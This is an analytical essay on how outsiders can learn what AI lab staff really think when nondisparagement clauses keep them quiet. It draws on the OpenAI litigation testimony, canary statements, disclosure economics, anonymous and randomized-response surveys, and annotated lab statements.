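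Todor Markov made the harshest statement, in a separate three-page declaration. He called Altman "a person of low integrity" who had lied to employees about how much he knew about the lifetime nondisparagement agreements. Markov concluded that Altman was probably lying about other things too, and that OpenAI had used its charter as a "smoke screen" to attract idealistic staff. OpenAI did not comment directly on what he said about Altman. It replied that its nonprofit "isn't going anywhere" and that it was adopting the same structure as labs where some of the former employees now worked.

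Markov had moved to Anthropic, and an employee of a rival has some reason to think badly of OpenAI. But he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. What he said went against his financial interest, so he is more likely to have believed it.

His declaration also shows a problem with treating the releases as an experiment. The concealed clause was one of his main grievances. OpenAI lifted it just as the public and its own staff learned about it, so people gained a new reason to criticise the company when they became free to do so. Someone who was content in April 2024 could have been furious by June, which means we can't assume that critics who appeared after the releases had been holding their criticism back.

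The judge did not admit the brief, ruling that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions then before the court. Fortune reported that in the same month, a group that included former OpenAI staff made a similar case in an open letter to state attorneys general, warning of a "palpable and identifiable threat" to OpenAI's charitable purpose.

### Sutskever's testimony

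Unlike the people discussed so far, a witness under oath mostly does not choose whether to speak. Lawyers pick the witnesses and the questions, lying is a crime, and a nondisparagement clause offers little excuse for refusing to answer. OpenAI's standard exit contract made an exception for court orders. This mattered for Ilya Sutskever, whom OpenAI's releases had not covered because, according to Piper, his clause was mutual.

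When Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he called its trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and endorsed its leaders by name (Fortune, 2024). Musk's lawyers questioned him for hours in October 2025, and part of the record is public as the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. He testified again at the trial on 11 May 2026.

| Subject | Public statements in 2024 | Sworn testimony |
|---|---|---|
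| Sam Altman | Endorsed him | In 2023, thought he showed "a consistent pattern of lying" and that the board should dismiss him |
| Greg Brockman | Endorsed him | Had sent the board a memo critical of him |
| Safe AGI | "Confident" that OpenAI would build it | Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI |
| Reason for leaving | A "very personally meaningful" project | "A big new vision" that suited a new company better |

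Sutskever's statements about Altman and Brockman are the hardest to reconcile. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the board acted in November 2023, and waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. At the request of independent directors, he compiled a 52-page memo. He sent it by a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. Six months after the board acted, Sutskever publicly endorsed both men.

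A gag clause can't fully explain why Sutskever praised the leadership in his farewell, because it only forbids criticism. He could have thanked his colleagues and said nothing about the leadership. He may have wanted to part on good terms, or to help a company in which he held an enormous stake. He may also have meant the praise. His testimony was mostly about what he believed in 2023, and a person can think a chief executive dishonest and still expect the company to succeed. But his farewell is a reason not to read much into praise from people who leave.

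Ilya Sutskever's reason for leaving OpenAI hardly changed under oath. ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company* reports that in 2024 he spoke of a personally meaningful project without giving details. The project turned out to be Safe Superintelligence, the company he founded that year. The memo he wrote for the board opened with complaints about Altman's honesty and management, although some onlookers had imagined that he was protesting against a dangerous secret project.

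One part of the memo did concern safety. In it, Sutskever accused Altman of misreporting a senior colleague's view on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed to go before OpenAI's deployment safety board. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether the model had gone through the board, and he said he did not know. The lawyer then asked whether Altman had supported or opposed taking it to the board. Sutskever replied that he had thought he knew in 2023, but realised in hindsight that he had not. He had relied on what Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told him, and had not checked with the colleague.

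Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Murati, as did the claims that Altman and Brockman had been pushed out of earlier jobs. Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people he named, because it "didn't occur" to him. If he had published all 52 pages in 2023, readers would probably have counted dozens of separate pieces of evidence from OpenAI's chief scientist, even though many of them depended on Murati's reliability. She may have been right about everything, but counting accusations that share a source can mislead, just as counting silent employees can when they are all silent for the same reason.

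Sutskever signed the November 2023 staff letter demanding Altman's return days after voting to dismiss him. Fortune (2026) reports that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and he said in his deposition that he had not been concerned about losing his equity at the time. So at least one person signed the letter while believing that Altman was a habitual liar. We don't know how many other signers had similar doubts.

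Sutskever had reasons both to protect OpenAI and to criticize it. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) puts his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so a 1% fall in the company's value would cost him $70 million. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. But he runs a competitor. The stake and the legal fees seem to be much larger considerations, and they make it more credible that he believed his criticism of Altman.

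The only thing he withheld in the deposition was the value of his stake, which he later gave at trial. His lawyer had told him not to say what it was worth, and he agreed that he knew of no other reason to withhold it. Listeners could therefore infer nothing about the size of the figure from his silence.

Helen Toner, a former board member, also testified, but she said less that was new. According to Fortune, she described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The board had made a similar complaint publicly in November 2023, when it announced that Altman had not been consistently candid.

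Compelled testimony includes people who might not have chosen to speak, but lawyers select the witnesses. In the OpenAI litigation, they called people who had run the company or tried to remove its chief executive, rather than a cross-section of staff, and asked about matters that could decide a case over its nonprofit status. The public therefore learned a great deal from two and a half years of litigation about Altman's relations with his board, but rather little about what the average researcher thinks of AI risk.

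### Why people say different things later

The former staff who filed the brief in 2025 were reacting to a restructuring plan that OpenAI had announced after the releases. Markov wrote that the announcement had "only served to further convince" him that the company's mission was a facade. Their brief is good evidence of what they thought in April 2025, but much weaker evidence of what they would have said in 2023 if OpenAI had let them, because OpenAI had not yet proposed the restructuring.

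Money seems to explain less of the delay than one might expect. Markov and Sutskever both spoke while holding large stakes, which is not what we would expect if people were waiting to sell their equity. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, was openly discussing the economic weaknesses of AI labs when Fortune (2026) interviewed him in July 2026, although a "huge proportion" of his net worth was in OpenAI equity he could not sell. Barnes had sold her equity the year before her release and was still fairly restrained. But this evidence is lopsided, because a list of people who spoke leaves out anyone whose equity kept them quiet. Vesting may affect when people resign more than whether they criticise. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that Google researchers who quit over safety did so after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested, unlike Jacob Coxon at Anthropic.

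Views can also change with hindsight. Sutskever told the lawyers that no new facts had changed his opinion of the GPT-4 Turbo episode, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also thought the board had rushed Altman's dismissal because it was inexperienced. If he had spoken freely in December 2023, he might have sounded more certain but been less accurate.

People also forget details when their accounts are delayed. Sutskever could not recall which director had asked for the memo, or exactly what the director had said. When a lawyer asked whether he had resigned in May 2024, he said he did not remember but that it sounded about right.

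### How far does the record support each prediction?

The prediction that lifting the clause would produce criticism came true on a small scale. Thirteen former OpenAI employees put their names to the 2024 letter, the 2025 brief or both. Saunders had refused to explain himself a few months earlier, and Hilton had been under the clause until shortly before he signed. Some of this criticism would probably have stayed private if OpenAI had kept enforcing silence. But the releases probably don't account for all thirteen people speaking out, because Kokotajlo and Krueger had never accepted the clause, some of the others may have left OpenAI after it was gone, and the scandal and the restructuring would have provoked criticism anyway.

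The comforting view is wrong if it means that staff had nothing at all to criticise, because these few people did. It is still possible that most former staff had no serious complaint. Only thirteen of the 500 or so people who may have signed, about 2.6%, joined either document.

The number of public critics depends on how many people have serious criticisms and how many of them are willing to publish them. If 15% of people with serious criticisms would speak, as in the earlier example, thirteen public critics would mean that about 87 people had them, or 17% of the 500. If only 5% would speak, the number would be about 260, more than half. We can't tell from the record which rate is closer to the truth.

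The record is more useful for judging other silences. The earlier odds of 194 to 1 from fifty silent leavers assumed that each had a 10% chance of speaking out if serious criticisms were common and they were free to talk. Only 2.6% of OpenAI's former staff spoke out, during nearly a year when the company was constantly in the news and others had organised documents for them to sign. At that rate, the same fifty silences favour the conclusion that serious criticisms were not common by only 3.7 to 1. So even without a gag clause, the silence of former staff was weaker evidence than it may have seemed.

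The releases provide some reassurance that no disaster known to many people is being hidden. If fifty former employees had known of one, and each had an independent 5% chance of making it public by late 2026, there would be a 92% chance that we would have heard. If only five had known, the chance would be 23%. Confidentiality agreements, which OpenAI never lifted, could lower both figures.

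## How can observers learn what staff think without relying on who speaks up?

Thirteen of the roughly 500 people who may have signed OpenAI's exit agreement put their names to the 2024 letter or the 2025 brief. To learn what the others think, observers need methods that don't depend on people volunteering criticism. They can try to find out who is free to talk, or ask staff directly in a way that protects those who answer.

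### Canary statements

The US National Security Agency sometimes forces a telecommunications provider to hand over customers' data and typically forbids it to tell anyone. Some companies therefore publish a "warrant canary", a statement on their websites that they have never received such a demand. A company that later received one could delete the statement without breaking the ban, and observant customers would guess why. The name comes from the canaries that coal miners used to take underground, which collapsed from poisonous gas before people noticed it.

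On 30 May 2024 the forum user aysja and a co-author proposed something similar in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. They had compiled an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff, and they invited anyone free of the exit terms to say so in a comment or email so they could update the list. By then, only five of the more than 500 possible signers had reported being released from the terms, and seven people had reported that they were not subject to them.

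The method relies on comparing former staff with one another, because they had posted no statements before they signed and so had nothing to delete. In the discussion of the post, someone gave the example of three former employees. If Bob and Joe announce that OpenAI has released them and Alice doesn't, her silence becomes more conspicuous.

Silence is more conspicuous when more of the people who have been released announce it. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to have released everybody or a random half. She then puts the chance that Alice is still bound at 25%. If Bob announces his release, a general release becomes more likely, so the chance that Alice is bound falls to 17%. If only 2% of released people announce it, Alice's silence leaves the figure at 17%, but if 90% do, her silence raises it to 67%. Few of OpenAI's former staff announced their release, so each announcement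 was better evidence that the silent people were also free than that they were still bound.

### Grossman, Milgrom and Dye on disclosure

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked out when listeners should treat silence as bad news. Grossman wrote about sellers who know the quality of their products, and Milgrom about a salesperson who can leave facts out but can't misstate them.

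Used cars illustrate the argument. Suppose their quality varies evenly from 0 to 100, and every seller can prove her car's quality at no cost. If nobody does, buyers expect a quality of 50 and pay accordingly, so every seller whose car is better than 50 gains by proving it. Buyers then expect the remaining cars to average 25, so sellers with cars above 25 gain by proving it too. This continues until only the seller of the worst car has no reason to disclose its quality. Buyers can therefore assume that any seller who stays silent has the worst car.

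This reasoning holds for former lab staff only if everyone free of a gag clause knows about the request, loses nothing by answering, and cares what observers believe. If it held, canary statements would work almost perfectly, because all of these people would say they were free and observers could conclude that the rest were bound. But few of the people on the OpenAI list seem to have met all three conditions.

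Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that people can keep bad news to themselves when listeners can't tell whether a silent person has anything to disclose. He was writing about company managers, who may or may not have private information about their firm's value. In the used-car market, suppose that one seller in ten, at random, has no inspection report. Sellers with bad cars can now pass for sellers without reports. The process stops when buyers value a silent seller's car at 24, and everyone with a report and a car worth less than that stays silent. If half the sellers have no report, it stops at 41.

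Observers of former lab staff face Dye's problem twice. They can't tell whether a silent person is bound by a concealed clause, or is free but never saw the post or doesn't answer strangers on forums. Because they don't know who is able to criticise a lab, they also can't tell whether someone who doesn't criticise it is content or gagged.

Labs themselves come closer to meeting Grossman's and Milgrom's conditions. A lab knows what its contracts contain and can prove it by publishing its standard employment, severance and exit agreements with the salary figures removed. So to find out whether a lab uses gag clauses, it makes more sense to ask the lab for its contracts than to ask five hundred people for statements. A lab's failure to publish is weak evidence that it uses them, because hardly any company publishes such documents and lawyers dislike doing so. It would be much stronger evidence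 if one or two competitors published theirs.

### Objections to canary statements

The legal argument for warrant canaries is that the US government can forbid speech far more easily than it can compel it, especially when the speech is false. One commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* doubted that this applies to private contracts, which can require a person to say things. The commenter had found nothing that rules out a contract requiring a statement both sides know to be false, although a court might refuse to enforce it. The commenter still expected the canaries to work, finding it hard to imagine OpenAI suing someone for failing to lie. But a lab could write its next agreement to prevent canaries, by forbidding staff to say whether they have signed anything. According to another commenter, Australia has already blocked some warrant canaries in a similar way, by making it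 illegal to disclose whether a warrant exists.

A canary statement can also be wrong or out of date. Chris Painter of METR wrote that he had never "to my knowledge" been in a nondisparagement agreement with OpenAI. That qualification is sensible, since the Google DeepMind staff who found a lifetime ban in their contracts in October 2026 could have denied it in good faith a month earlier. A person who was under no such agreement in 2024 may have signed one when she left her next job. Some forum users therefore date their statements and promise to update them every year.

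Most people who ignore a request for a canary statement probably have reasons unrelated to any contract. Jacob Hilton's explanations for why so few people announced their release, such as wanting to stay out of a controversy, also apply here. An observer who assumes that a contract explains their silence will be wrong about many of them.

The original post shows how easily that can happen. Its authors were especially concerned about former staff who now worked in safety testing or AI policy, and they named nine of them. Four soon turned out not to be bound by the agreement: Painter, Geoffrey Irving and Remco Zwetsloot said they had not signed it, and Beth Barnes said OpenAI had released her. The authors had said only that these people might be bound, and they corrected the post promptly, but a reader of the first version could have wrongly concluded that a named person was not independent.

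Baker's *Which of the names below will I receive significant evidence* (2024) was a play-money betting market on the same nine names. Baker would settle a bet as "yes" if he received evidence by the end of the year that the person was free. Traders gave most of the people who had not yet answered about a 60% chance of a "yes". The remaining 40% was not simply the chance that the person was bound, because it also included the chance that they were free but ignored the question. Baker hesitated even over Barnes, who had described her situation in detail, because he misread her account of which agreements the release covered.

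Such a campaign puts the most pressure on people still bound by a secret clause, since they can't answer honestly without breaking it. Some of them may have no complaint about their old employer.

A commenter on the canary post suggested a fairer arrangement, in which people entering independent leadership positions would clearly state their conflicts of interest, including legal obligations. An institute that tests the labs' models could ask every candidate about these before appointing them. A candidate bound by a clause she must keep secret might have to decline to answer, but she would do so in private, and could first ask her old lab to release her. Because every candidate would get the same question, none would have to take it as an accusation.

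### Surveys of people who work on AI

Observers can learn more about staff opinions from an anonymous survey than from finding out whether staff are free to criticise a lab, because that freedom doesn't show whether they want to. A survey can also reach people who would never sign a letter or talk to a reporter.

Rob Bensinger made an early attempt in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* (2021). He sent two questions about existential risk, roughly the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster, to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 (38%) replied. He warned that people's views may have affected whether they replied, and that the totals left out the many caveats respondents had added.

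A low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose 60% of the people who answer a survey say they are very worried. If 38% of those invited answered, the share among everyone invited could be from 23%, if none of the others are very worried, to 85%, if all of them are. If only 10% answered, it could be from 6% to 96%. These are extremes, but ordinary differences in who replies can also distort the result. If 30% of a lab's staff are worried, and 20% of them reply compared with 10% of their colleagues, then 46% of the replies will come from worried people.

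AI Impacts, a research group, has run a much larger series of surveys of people who publish AI research. It conducted the latest in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, 1,489 people gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median was 10% and the mean 18%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that people have underestimated how robust the group's methods are, partly because it once described them too briefly. But only about a tenth of the people contacted responded, and even a careful method can't recover the opinions of the rest.

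The wording of the question matters as much as the response rate. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which 3,718 researchers said in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only 3% mentioned existential risk, and many more mentioned harmful uses of AI. This can be consistent with the AI Impacts figures, because a researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction may still worry most about fraud or surveillance, which she is nearly certain will happen. An observer who wants to know whether lab staff fear a catastrophe has to ask about that directly, and should also ask what else they fear.

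None of these figures specifically describes the staff of the leading labs, such as OpenAI. In the Responsible AI UK survey, the 3% figure was about the same for academia and industry, but industry includes many companies that don't build the most capable models. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) sorts 111 experts into safety researchers, academics and people in industry, with no separate group for staff of the leading labs.

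AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, surveys lab staff directly. The survey is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks about concerns that staff might raise, what stops them, how their companies evaluate concerns, and which channels they could use. These questions are better suited to learning why staff stay quiet than how dangerous they think AI is. AIWI says it doesn't compare or rank companies, so its planned report may not show whether staff at one lab are more afraid to speak than staff at another.

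AIWI has to verify that its respondents work at the labs without learning who they are. It recruits through channels that give it some idea of where people work, asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, and removes contradictory responses. It promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to spot impostors. That metadata may be harmless, such as how long a respondent took. But a nervous engineer could reasonably hesitate to respond, and AIWI most needs answers from the most nervous engineers.

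The headline figure from another survey should carry little weight. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of "AI workers" surveyed by Movchan Agency said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Of those asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. But "AI workers" could include many people outside the leading labs, and the question covered concerns about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so an engineer who was once afraid to challenge a colleague's inflated accuracy figure would count among the 82%. The figure is also close to the 85% that Milliken and colleagues found in 2003 among 40 employees who did not work in AI, so it may show only that people dislike contradicting others in meetings.

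Asking staff about their lab's practices may reveal more about the lab than asking them to estimate probabilities. Two engineers who disagree about the chance of extinction should still be able to agree on whether their lab tested its last model before releasing it. GovAI's *New Survey* asked experts which safety practices labs should follow and found broad agreement on many of them. A survey of lab staff could also ask whether their own lab follows each one.

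### Interviews and unnamed sources

Interviews provide detail that a questionnaire can't, but the people who agree to them are rarely typical. In autumn 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published filmed interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania reports that Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that safety teams are overrepresented. Only one of the twelve had worked at Anthropic.

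Journalists can protect people who wouldn't appear on film. The Irish Times report on Jacob Coxon's resignation drew on a dozen employees at several companies, who described encrypted chats and private dinners about the dangers of AI. Six said that some staff were urging executives to pause development. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources for her article on unreleased models. Outside researchers can protect sources too. In March 2024, two months before the OpenAI disclosures, TIME reported on concerns that lab employees had shared with Gladstone AI, a consultancy, which passed on the concerns without naming the employees or their companies. An outsider who only watched who spoke in public would have missed these concerns.

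Readers can't tell from a reporter's interviews how common a view is among staff, because they don't know how many people the reporter approached or how many of those were content. It would be better to draw 200 names at random from a lab's staff list and follow up until 160 had answered an anonymous questionnaire. If 40% of the 160 were worried, the share among all 200 would be between 32% and 52%, whatever the other 40 thought. If an open link drew 2,000 replies from a staff of 10,000 and 40% of those respondents were worried, the share among all staff could be anywhere from 8% to 88%.

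### Randomized response

Staff may not trust a promise of anonymity, especially after OpenAI had several people unlock their phones during its 2026 leak investigation. Randomized response, a technique that Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, protects respondents even if someone links their names to their answers.

Suppose the question is "Do you think your lab is taking unacceptable risks?" Each respondent tosses two coins where nobody can see them. If both land heads, she answers yes whatever she thinks. If both land tails, she answers no. Otherwise she tells the truth. So half of the answers are truthful, a quarter are forced yeses and a quarter are forced noes. If p is the share of staff who would truthfully say yes, then

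share answering yes = 0.25 + 0.5 × p

If 40% answer yes, then p = (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 30%. The researcher learns roughly how many people think their lab is taking unacceptable risks, but can't tell which ones, because anyone who said yes may have tossed two heads.

The protection is only partial. A worried person answers yes 75% of the time and an unworried person 25% of the time, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of 3. If 30% of staff are worried, a manager who saw one employee's yes should raise the chance that she is worried from 30% to 56%. That may be enough to make the manager suspicious, but it would be a poor basis for dismissing anyone. The coin toss might also help protect staff bound by a nondisparagement clause, since a lawyer would have trouble showing that a yes was criticism rather than the result of the toss, but it would be risky to be the first to test this defense in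 court.

Adding noise makes the estimate less precise. With 200 respondents, the standard error of the share answering yes is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Dividing by 0.5 to recover p doubles this to about 7 points, so the 95% range for p runs from about 16% to 44%. A direct question to 200 people who all answered truthfully would have a standard error of about 3 points. To match that, the coin-toss survey would need more than 900 people, which is feasible at a lab with thousands of staff but not in a team of 20, where the standard error would be about 22 points.

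Respondents also have to follow the instructions. Some people who toss two heads will refuse to say yes, because they don't want to accuse their employer even when the rules require it. If a fifth of respondents answered no regardless, the share of yeses would fall from 40% to 32%, and the estimate of p from 30% to 14%. The technique doesn't help with people who never open the survey. It is most useful when staff are willing to take part but afraid of a leak.

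### Christiano's annotated statements

Surveys measure general opinion, but outsiders often want to know whether a particular claim by a lab is true. In the canary discussion, Beth Barnes recalled an idea that Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, published on his blog in 2018. A lab would mark certain official statements as "underlined". Its employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions to an underlined statement, and the public would see these beside it.

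Barnes thought this would suit promises to halt development. A lab might promise to pause at a certain level of capability until a certain safeguard is in place. If the team responsible had not started work on the safeguard, anyone on the team could say so directly under the promise. The 2024 letter asked for an anonymous way to take concerns to a company's board and to regulators, but under Christiano's proposal the public would see the concerns too.

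Annotation would make silence far more informative, because outsiders would know that every employee could speak about the exact claim underlined with little effort or risk. Suppose 20 people would know if an underlined statement were false, and an observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that it is. If each of the 20 had a 1% chance of exposing a false statement, as might be true today, silence from all of them would lower the observer's estimate only to 45%. If an easy, anonymous channel raised each person's chance to 10%, the same silence would lower the estimate to 11%.

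For this to work, staff would have to believe they were anonymous, and it would be hard to convince them of that if the system ran on the lab's own servers. An outside body could run it instead. A ring signature, a cryptographic method from 2001, can prove that someone on a list of employees wrote a message without revealing who. It can't protect the writer if only three people know the fact disclosed, because their managers could guess who wrote the message. The lab would also have to exempt annotations from its gag clauses, and someone would have to check them for trade secrets without removing everything embarrassing.

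A single disgruntled employee could contradict every statement the lab made, and the lab might be unable to rebut her without revealing confidential information. Letting colleagues anonymously endorse or dispute an annotation would help, since readers would give more weight to an objection that 30 people supported than to one that 30 people rejected. A lab could also protect itself by underlining only vague statements, such as "We take safety seriously", that are almost impossible to contradict. Readers would need to notice which important promises the lab had not underlined.

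Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee that September. He is now in a much better position to argue for such a scheme than he was as a blogger.

### What would each method cost a lab?

| Method | Cost to the lab | What outsiders would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Canary statements | Almost nothing, and the lab need not agree | Who is free to speak, if most free people answer |
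| Published contracts | Little, unless the terms are embarrassing | What people on the standard terms have signed |
| Anonymous survey | A little staff time and perhaps bad headlines | How common a view is, if most people reply |
| Randomized response | The same, with a larger sample | How common a view is, less precisely |
| Annotated statements | Public contradiction of its official claims | Whether insiders dispute a particular claim |

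Publishing contracts is the obvious place to start, because a lab can do it in a day and its former staff don't have to do anything. A survey takes more time, but not much. If all of the roughly 5,600 people whom LinkedIn listed at Anthropic in July 2026 spent five minutes on a questionnaire, it would take about 470 hours of work. Annotated statements would be the most useful for checking whether a lab keeps its promises, but a lab's lawyers and press office would also resist them most, because the company would lose control over what appears next to its own words.

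A lab that ran a survey would be tempted to publish only flattering results. If it published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether it disliked the results or had never run a survey, which is Dye's problem again. The lab could solve this by announcing the questions and a publication date before sending out the survey, and by having an outside body collect the answers. Everyone would then know that the results existed, and if the date passed without them, readers could fairly assume that they were bad.
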